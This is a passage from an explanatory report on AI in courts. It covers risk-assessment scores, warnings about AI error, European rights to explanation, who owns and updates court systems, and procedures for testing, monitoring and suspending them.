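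- The maker has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
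- Its makers developed it for decisions by the prison and probation authorities, not for sentencing.

The limits are hard to apply. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone, but may consider it when assessing whether the offender can live safely in the community under supervision. An offender who can't will usually go to prison, so a judge who uses the score for the second question has to ignore it for the first, which is nearly the same. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the limits by explaining that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. The distinction is real, but a defendant can't tell which the judge did.

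Loomis's judge had not seen the five cautions. The sentence stood partly because the judge later stated that, without the score, "the sentence would have been exactly the same". Nobody could test that statement, and the judge making it was defending a decision that was being challenged. A provisional sentence written before the judge opened the assessment would have been much better evidence. Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, which would at least have given Loomis some reasoning to challenge.

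### Do the warnings change decisions?

The five cautions are addressed to judges, so they protect defendants only if they change what judges do. Engel and Grgić-Hlača, in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, tested them on 878 Americans with jury experience. Participants considered 50 past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years.

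The warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also became no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended. Rewriting the warnings in plain language or adding that the machine's predictions were not very accurate made essentially no difference.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača then tried stronger measures, giving participants feedback and paying them for correct answers. This had a small effect, which became clearer when they added strong graphical warnings. Participants followed the advice less often, but they rejected it more when it was closer to the truth. A general warning can make readers trust a tool less without helping them tell its good advice from its bad.

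Judges may respond differently from former jurors, and sentencing involves more than the yes-or-no choice in a bail case. A judge who sees the same five cautions for years may stop reading them, or may learn when they matter. Still, the experiment doesn't support the idea that warnings can make up for a secret method.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants classified images of fictitious tissue samples with help from an AI system that made systematic mistakes. Participants who were warned about errors followed fewer of the system's wrong suggestions. Emphasising the system's errors (20% wrong) reduced the tendency to follow them more than emphasising its accuracy (80% correct).

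The results probably differed because these participants could check each suggestion against the image, while the former jurors could not check a forecast. Even so, in the third experiment, people who had the AI system's help made more errors than people who worked without it. A court should therefore express a system's reliability as an error rate and tell the reader where to check, but it shouldn't expect a warning to make up for a bad tool's errors.

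### Rights to an explanation in Europe

European data protection law gives people more rights than Loomis had, but mainly when no human makes the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when a national law authorises the decision and includes safeguards. Article 15 entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions. A judge who only consults a score seems to fall outside both articles, because the judge makes the decision.

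A case about credit scores complicates this. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will pay a debt, and banks use the score to decide on loans. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA had argued that it only prepared a decision that the bank then made. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes two of the court's reasons: a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", and treating the score as mere preparation would have left a gap in people's legal protection.

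By the same reasoning, if a judge nearly always followed a score, the score would count as the decision. But a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that a judge draws strongly on the score. In Dane County, the judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendation almost as often when the judge had not seen the recommendation. Virginia's judges often rejected their tool's advice, unlike the banks that used SCHUFA's scores. The argument that the system makes the decision would be stronger against a court that approved nearly every default judgment a system proposed.

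There are other reasons why a party can't count on SCHUFA to find out what a judge did with a score. The ruling concerned private lending, and the Court of Justice might be reluctant to extend it to judges. Criminal courts generally fall under a separate directive with its own rule on automated decisions. The GDPR protects people, not companies, so the builder's firm could not use it. Countries may also restrict some of these rights to protect judicial independence and court proceedings.

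The right is quite strong where it applies. In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check by the company Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains that the customer was entitled to an explanation that let them understand and challenge the decision. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), the company must describe the "procedure and principles" well enough for people to understand which of their data it used. If the company believes this would reveal a trade secret, it must go to an authority or court, which balances the two sides' interests.

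That would have been a better way to handle Loomis's complaint. A judge could have examined the COMPAS formula in private and decided how much the defence needed to see. Loomis would have learned more from a few recalculated scores than from the whole formula. They could have shown, for instance, how his rating would have changed with two arrests instead of 12.

The EU AI Act comes closer to covering a judge who consults a system. Article 26 requires users of the listed high-risk systems to inform people when a system helps to make a decision about them. Article 86 lets people who suffer serious adverse effects ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Both articles apply even if the system did not decide alone. But the duties on courts that use high-risk systems have not started yet, and neither article covers systems outside the high-risk category,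 such as the Commission's chronology tool. An email missing from a chronology can matter as much as a bad score, so a court should disclose the output of such tools even where no law requires it.

### Why public acceptance proves little

Some courts may worry that telling people about AI will damage trust. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) explain that people obey the law partly because they consider its procedures fair, so robot judges could weaken obedience if people see them as less fair. The evidence on hybrid adjudication is reassuring so far. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) asked 264 people to rate a legal decision after learning whether it came from a human, an AI system or both. Participants rated the AI system's decision as less fair than the human one, but the joint decision as about as fair.

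*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found the same result in two experiments with 7,651 participants. Participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. They considered the algorithm less fair than the human. Even minimal human review removed this gap, which is why courts shouldn't take too much comfort from the result.

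The effect was complete among White and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. According to an abstract of an earlier version from ACLE (2025), a law and economics centre in Amsterdam, the gap between robot and human courts was smaller among Black participants to begin with. One possible explanation is that people who trust human judges less think they have less to lose from a machine. A court would be wrong to treat the remaining doubts as a public relations problem, because people who do not fully approve of a minimal review may have good reason.

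In the earlier version, the researchers described the human review as either thorough or brief, and even a brief one closed the gap. If people approve of both equally, their approval isn't evidence that a court's review is sound. A survey could find that 80% of litigants call the procedure fair whether judges read every page or sign drafts after a glance. Chen and colleagues warn that this insensitivity to how thorough the review is raises the risk of human-washing.

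Well-written reasons carry a similar risk. *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) found that sufficiently individual reasons improved the perceived fairness of automated public decisions more than that of human ones, and largely closed the gap between the two. Reasons that address a person's own case are valuable, but a language model can write them just as easily for a wrong decision. A notice that only states that "a judge has reviewed this decision" may win people's approval without giving them anything to check.

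### A notice and objection procedure for a small claim

Suppose a court uses a system in the builder's case to prepare a list of dates and a list of disputed points. Before the judge decides anything, the court could send both parties the lists with this notice:

> The court used a computer system to prepare the two enclosed lists from the claim, the response and the documents you both sent. It did not suggest who should win. In our last test, it missed or misstated 4 out of every 100 important dates. Please check the lists. If anything is wrong or missing, tell us within 14 days by form, letter or phone and, if you can, say which document shows the mistake. You do not need a lawyer, and there is no fee. If you and the other side disagree about a correction, the judge will decide that point from the original documents. Objecting will not count against you. If you do not reply, the judge will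 still check the lists, and you can still raise a mistake at the hearing.

The figure of 4 in 100 is invented, and a court would have to replace it with its own test result. The procedure behind the notice could work as follows:

1. The software saves the documents the system read, the prompt, the model version and the output.
2. The court sends the lists to both parties. If one of them objects, the other has seven days to answer.
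3. If they agree on a correction, court staff make it. If they don't, the judge reads the original documents and decides the point before opening any draft judgment.
4. The judgment names each step at which the court used a system, and answers each disputed objection in a sentence or two.
5. For 14 days after the judgment, a party can object that it relies on a system's mistake that the party had no fair chance to correct. A different judge examines that point from the original documents and reopens the case only if the mistake could have changed the result.
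6. A party who gives a specific reason to suspect the prompt or the model can ask for the saved record. The second judge reads it first and removes anything that would reveal the first judge's deliberations.

In the builder's case, the homeowner would notice that the email of 3 March is missing and send a copy. The builder might reply that the email concerned a window, not the roof. The judge would then read the email and decide what it meant, which is the judge's job anyway. If nobody noticed the omission until after the judgment, the second judge would ask whether an earlier complaint could have changed the outcome. That test is less harsh than the Indian rule on invented precedents.

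Objections have to stay narrow for the court to save time overall. Suppose the system saves ten minutes on each of 10,000 claims a year, or about 1,670 hours, and one party objects in a tenth of the cases. If each objection takes 15 minutes, the court spends 250 hours on them. If each led to a new two-hour hearing, the court would spend 2,000 hours, more than the system saved. Some people will want to refuse the system altogether, and a court could allow this, but their cases should not wait longer as a result.

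The procedure does little for people who never reply, such as most defendants in the Los Angeles debt cases. Someone who ignores a claim will probably ignore a list of dates too. When a defendant is absent, the court should use some of the time it saves to have a second person check the lists against the file.

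## Who owns, updates and stops the system

The people who control the system choose the sources it searches, the categories it sorts claims into, and defaults such as whether it proposes an outcome. A homeowner who spots a missing email can get one chronology corrected, but only the people who control the system can stop it from leaving similar emails out of the next thousand. It would be a scandal if a minister phoned 500 judges and urged them to be sceptical of late complaints about leaking roofs, but the minister could influence the same judges without their noticing by having the system label such complaints "out of time".

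Satterthwaite (2025), the UN's expert on the independence of judges and lawyers, recommends in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* that judges decide whether to adopt any technology that might affect their work. This would protect courts from the government, but not necessarily individual judges from senior judges, who may also want to steer decisions.

### A system owned by a justice ministry

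Polish courts use a program called SLPS to assign cases to judges at random. EU Law Radar explains that the justice minister, a member of the government, developed the program and wrote its rules. The source code is secret, so neither the judges nor the parties can check how it works, and a judge has no remedy against an allocation. Satterthwaite describes one draw in which a judge received 56 cases while others received few or none. The imbalance could have an innocent explanation, such as a correction for an earlier absence, but outsiders can't verify it. In 2025 a Warsaw court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to rule on the system.

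SLPS takes no part in the judge's reasoning, but it can influence results by determining who judges a case. A ministry that also ran a drafting tool would have far more influence. ENCJ, the European network of judicial councils, reports that there are proposals in several countries to move court servers to new state institutions. The vice-president of Portugal's judicial council called it "constitutionally illegitimate" for the government to dominate the courts' computer system.

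Ministries have the money and often the engineers, and voters can remove a government that wastes either. Stuttgart's court built OLGA with its state ministry, but judges chose the details and categories. Other courts could divide responsibility the same way, with the ministry paying for the system and judges controlling its content and the records of how each judge uses it.

### A system owned by the top court

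A court that owns its AI model can still depend on outsiders. China's Supreme People's Court launched its own language model, Faxin, in November 2024. According to *AI for China's Courts* (Sprick, 2026), the model draws on four court databases, one of which holds almost 160 million decisions. The court's publishing house manages the project, but Tsinghua University and a company called Modelbest did the technical work. Modelbest's investors include Huawei and the city governments of Beijing and Shenzhen.

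Marketing material for Faxin says that it "steadfastly upholds a correct political orientation". Its legal ability is less clear, because Sprick found no results for it on LawBench, a Chinese test of legal models. Other models did well on that test at predicting criminal sentences but much worse at citing and applying specific articles of law.

The Supreme People's Court is also moving all Chinese courts onto one platform for handling cases. Local courts previously built separate systems that did not share data. The court (Supreme People's Court, 2026) reports that the online filing rate for civil cases in Hunan rose by 15 percentage points after a trial of the platform, and that regions that had used it for more than six months had lower appeal rates than the national average. But it gives no earlier rates for those regions, which may have had fewer appeals all along. Even if appeals did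 fall, the cause could be better rulings or losing parties seeing less point in appealing.

The platform collects data from every court in real time. The court describes this as a shift from supervising judges afterwards to warning them during a case and preventing problems beforehand. Court leaders already reviewed 14.16 million cases in 2025, equivalent to nearly two-fifths of the 36.2 million that Chinese courts concluded. *2026 Supreme People’s Court Work Report, Part II* (Zhu and Finder, 2026) explains that the platform enables supervision of every case from start to finish, while judges keep sole responsibility for the result. This gives judges a strong reason to follow the system, because superiors can see any departure from it and the judge alone takes the blame if the departure was wrong. Satterthwaite warns that Chinese tools for evaluating decisions already reward conformity.

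### National rules and court-built tools in Brazil

Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) sets rules for the whole judiciary but lets each court develop tools. The Supreme Court's VICTOR, for example, helps assess whether appeals are admissible. Satterthwaite cites a few seconds per case for VICTOR, compared with 44 minutes for a person. The comparison excludes VICTOR's errors and the time needed to check its output.

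CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) classifies systems by risk. It bans systems whose results nobody can revise, and systems that predict reoffending from people's traits or behaviour as grounds for a judicial decision. A sentence based on a COMPAS score would probably break this rule. High-risk uses include weighing evidence and concluding how the law applies to particular facts. Summarising documents, grouping cases and drafting text on a judge's instructions are low-risk, whereas the EU AI Act treats drafting a judgment as high-risk.

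Brazilian courts may not use private or outside language models for high-risk work. This rule can be hard to apply because preparing for a high-risk task counts as low-risk. A judge hearing an air-passenger claim could probably use an outside model to list the rulings on bird strikes, but not to conclude that the airline owes nothing. A memo listing only the rulings that favour the airline would come close to that conclusion, yet it would still formally count as preparation.

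A national committee supervises the rules. Its voting members are judges and court officials, while representatives of lawyers, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society may only speak. This keeps control within the judiciary but gives no vote to the people most likely to notice harm to the parties. But the bar association and prosecutors can see a system's impact assessment and, if there are signs that the system violates fundamental rights, ask the committee to consider an audit.

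### Systems that courts buy

In the United States, the company Learned Hand sells courts an AI clerk that combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. LAist reports that the Superior Court of Los Angeles County has a contract worth about $314,000 and plans to test the tool in criminal, family and probate cases. Riverside County has a $10,000 agreement, and attorneys there use the tool mainly to draft research memos for judges. The company said it had tested for accuracy and bias but had not yet published the results.

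Its founder, Shlomo Klapper, calls the product a "judicial sous chef" and points out that judges can trace each sentence of a draft order to a source, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026). The county's district attorney, Nathan Hochman, worries that drafts of tentative rulings could subtly sway judges. Source links don't fully answer this concern, because they can't show what a draft leaves out.

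Buying a system gives a court quick access to strong models, and a trial contract costs much less than building one. But it also gives the company influence over many courts at once. According to Stanford Law School's *Shlomo Klapper*, a biography on a conference site, the tool is used in courts in ten states that serve more than 20 million people. If the software always presented the claimant's arguments first, it could affect cases in all those courts.

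Leaving a vendor gets harder as a court accumulates templates, notes and habits that work only with the vendor's product. Satterthwaite warns that courts have few suppliers to choose from, and argues that they should not have to keep paying a licence fee to access their own data. A contract should therefore let the court export its data in a usable form, have an independent expert test the system, and refuse model updates it has not checked. It should also specify who pays if a fault in the product forces the court to reopen cases, because making the judge responsible for every ruling doesn't settle that.

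| System | Data | Checks | Responsibility for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland's SLPS | Ministry's program allocates the cases | Source code is secret | Judge has no remedy against an allocation |
| China's Faxin and unified platform | Court databases feed the model, and the platform collects case data in real time | Publisher reviews content, but Sprick found no results on legal accuracy | Judge alone |
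| Brazil's Resolution 615 | No unauthorised training on court data; confidential files need anonymising or equivalent protection | Regular audits of high-risk systems and public summaries of their impact | Judge remains fully responsible |
| Learned Hand in US courts | Depends on the contract | Company tests the tool, and judges can trace sentences to sources | Judge answers for the ruling; compensation depends on the contract |

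### The silent trial and the limited start

Whoever owns the system, the court should begin with a silent trial, in which the system processes new cases but the judges don't see its output. Staff then compare that output with the case file and the judge's decision. The Michigan Supreme Court ran a similar test on past cases before signing its contract, with pilot users comparing the tool's output with the court's own work, according to a press release from Learned Hand (2025). New cases are a harder test, because a language model's training data may include a court's published rulings.

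A trial without a serious error doesn't prove that the system is safe. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit for *p* of roughly 3/*n*. After 300 cases without a serious error, the true rate could still be 1%, or 100 serious errors a year in a court that decides 10,000 cases annually.

A silent trial also can't show how judges react to the output, so the court should next try the system with a few judges and one type of case. The task should be one where mistakes are easy to reverse, such as extracting dates from undisputed invoices. Other judges should handle similar cases without the system for comparison. Stuttgart's panels were similarly cautious when they introduced their standard data order. The court should expand use of the system only if judges also catch enough planted errors.

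### Monitoring by type of case and party

Once the system is in regular use, an overall error rate can hide a serious problem. Suppose the system handles 4,000 claims from people with lawyers and gets 1% wrong, and 1,000 from people without lawyers and gets 6% wrong. That makes 100 errors in 5,000 claims, an overall error rate of only 2%.

If the court checked 200 claims at random, only about 40 would come from people without lawyers, and the court would expect to find two or three errors among them, too few to tell a real difference from chance. If it checked 200 claims from each group, it would expect to find about 12 errors in the claims from people without lawyers and two in the others. The court should also record which side each error hurts, because a system that misses only homeowners' emails is more worrying than one that misses homeowners' and builders' emails equally often.

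In Brazil, courts must report harmful incidents to the national committee within 72 hours of identifying them. These reports help other courts that use the same tool, but they can't replace regular checks because the deadline starts only once somebody has noticed the incident.

### Updating the system

A court has to update its system when the law changes, as Stuttgart did after the diesel rulings of 2023. It also has to retest the system when a supplier changes the underlying model. A product that combines models from three companies can change whenever any of them releases a new version.

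Before approving an update, a court should check which test files the new version gets wrong, not just how many. Suppose the old and new versions each get 20 of 500 test files wrong, with only five files in common. Both are 96% accurate, but the new version makes 15 errors that the old one did not, and judges who have learned the old version's weaknesses won't expect them. The court should read those 15 files before switching, and keep the old version available in case the new one fails.

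Brazil's rules require the courts' case software to list the models in use, their versions and the date of the last update to that list. Courts must also keep earlier versions of the data they used to develop a system for at least a year after replacing them. With these records, an investigator could establish which version produced a disputed summary, but courts could delete the older data before a three-year appeal ends.

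### When to stop

The CNJ requires courts to correct, suspend or withdraw a system that proves discriminatory or incompatible with the CNJ's principles, and to discontinue it if they can't remove the discriminatory bias. A court also needs to set a numerical limit for ordinary errors before launch, when nobody is attached to the system yet.

A court that accepts a 2% error rate could check 100 random outputs a month and suspend the system if it finds six or more errors. If the true rate stays at 2%, the court would suspend the system by chance in about 1.5% of months, or roughly once every five years. If the rate rises to 8%, there is an 82% chance that the first monthly check would lead to suspension. Some errors, such as including a confidential address in a document sent to the other side, should lead to suspension after a single case.

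The court should name a judge who can suspend the system the same day without asking the vendor or the ministry. It also needs a list of the cases the system worked on, so that it can find and warn the affected parties, and enough staff to continue without the system. If a Pakistani court had cut its judges from ten to eight and relied on JudgeGPT to make up the difference, switching the tool off would leave the court with a fifth less capacity than it had before adopting it, and the court would be tempted to keep a faulty system running.

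### One error in every courtroom

Consistency is a benefit of shared systems. Two passengers on the same delayed flight should not get different results because different judges read their files. But an error in a shared system can also lead every judge who uses it to make the same mistake.

Suppose ten judges face the same legal question, and each has a 20% chance of answering it wrongly. If they decide independently, two of them will be wrong on average. The chance that all ten are right is about 11%, and the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten million. If all ten follow a system that also has a 20% chance of being wrong, two will still be wrong on average, but there is an 80% chance that everyone is right and a 20% chance that everyone is wrong.

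Whether disagreement between judges is better than a shared error depends largely on how easily someone can discover the mistake. When judges disagree, the parties and the appeal courts can see that something needs settling, and a shared error removes that sign. If a system wrongly measured every flight delay by landing time, the uniform results would look like settled law, and few passengers would appeal.

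A shared error is easier to repair once someone finds it. The court can correct the definition once and search its records for every affected flight, whereas correcting ten judges' separate misunderstandings means finding each one. This works only if the court has saved the records and has a procedure for reopening final cases. Leaving some randomly chosen cases outside the system would help the court find the error sooner.

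Who owns, updates and stops a system matters most where such systems have spread widely. In China, 91% of courts used tools that help with sentencing, according to an official 2023 report cited by Sprick. Zheng reports that Shenzhen's drafting system will expand to dozens more cities.

### Could the law freeze?

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, warned in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (2019) that the software courts use may keep the law from changing. A system that learns from past rulings tends to repeat their answers. Judges who accept those answers produce more rulings of the same kind, which may train the next version. Judges from common law countries, where courts develop much of the law through precedent, raised a similar worry with Satterthwaite. Judges from civil law countries, which rely more on codes, worried instead that AI might follow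 precedent more closely than their law allows.

One reply is that judges already follow precedent, and that software can change faster than the habits of a thousand judges. OLGA's redesign partly supports this, but it shows only that a system can adapt after higher courts have changed the law. Given Crootof's warning, it is also unclear whether such changes would still begin. The change in the diesel cases began with a case from another German court.

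Suppose judges apply an outdated rule in 1,000 cases a year and depart from it in 2% of them. If one departure in ten reaches the top court, that court gets two chances a year to reconsider the rule. If the system cuts departures to 0.2%, the court gets one chance every five years. Losing parties can also prompt change by appealing against rulings that follow the old rule, but that route works poorly for small claims.

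Another reply is that the result depends on how the court sets up the system. A language model can generate arguments against a precedent as easily as for it. When a party asks the judge to depart from a rule, the court could have the system present the best case for departing. It could also have the system flag arguments that don't match any earlier case. Neither feature would help if the court's managers treated every departure as a mistake.

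### What international guidance asks for

UNESCO, the Council of Europe and Satterthwaite all want humans to keep control, but they emphasise different duties for institutions. UNESCO's guidelines cover a system's whole life, from procurement and design to continuing evaluation, according to CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts*. They also call for a clear division of responsibility and for systems that outsiders can audit. They are meant as a reference for national and local rules, so a court can adopt the principles without committing to a particular test.

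CEPEJ's guidelines cover the phases of introducing a system, technical safeguards, training and risk management. CEPEJ also addresses the state's responsibility. Satterthwaite goes furthest on who should decide, proposing that judges choose the tools after consulting technologists, lawyers and the public, test them in pilots, and publish key information so that people can challenge them. Judges would also consider whether a simpler solution would work just as well.

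Courts have shown much less than this guidance asks for. In a 2023 UNESCO survey that Satterthwaite cites, up to 44% of people working in justice systems had used AI for work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines. The Council of Europe now lists 176 digital tools for courts, 51 of them added in 2025, but being listed does not show that a tool works.

Pakistan's judiciary took part in a randomised trial that published its results, including unflattering ones about declining use. Los Angeles opened its default judgments to an outside audit. Brazil has binding rules on registration, audits and withdrawal, which go further than guidance, though courts may not follow them. Examples of courts stopping a system because it made too many errors are harder to find. Satterthwaite mentions that some states switched off chatbots, but they did so because too few people used them.

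### Courts without digital files

All these tasks require digital files, and many courts still work on paper. Satterthwaite describes a legal assistant that covers only housing repairs in New York City. Five people took 13 months to gather and digitise the law and other material for it, which is more than five person-years of work. A country without a national database of statutes and judgments would have to do this for every field of law before a retrieval system could answer reliably.

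Digitizing case files adds to the cost. Suppose a court has 200,000 paper files of 50 pages each, and one worker can prepare and scan 500 pages an hour. Scanning them all would take 20,000 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work for one person, before anyone checked the scans or typed in the handwritten pages. Starting with new cases would cost much less, but would leave the court with few past cases on which to test a system.

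In its submission to Satterthwaite, Mozambique warned that justice could move at two speeds, digital in richer countries and on paper in poorer ones. Satterthwaite recommends free public databases of each country's law and a global AI fund with part of its money reserved for legal uses. A court with a small budget should probably pay for the legal database first. Judges, lawyers and people without lawyers can search it, and it remains useful if the court later rejects or switches off its AI system.
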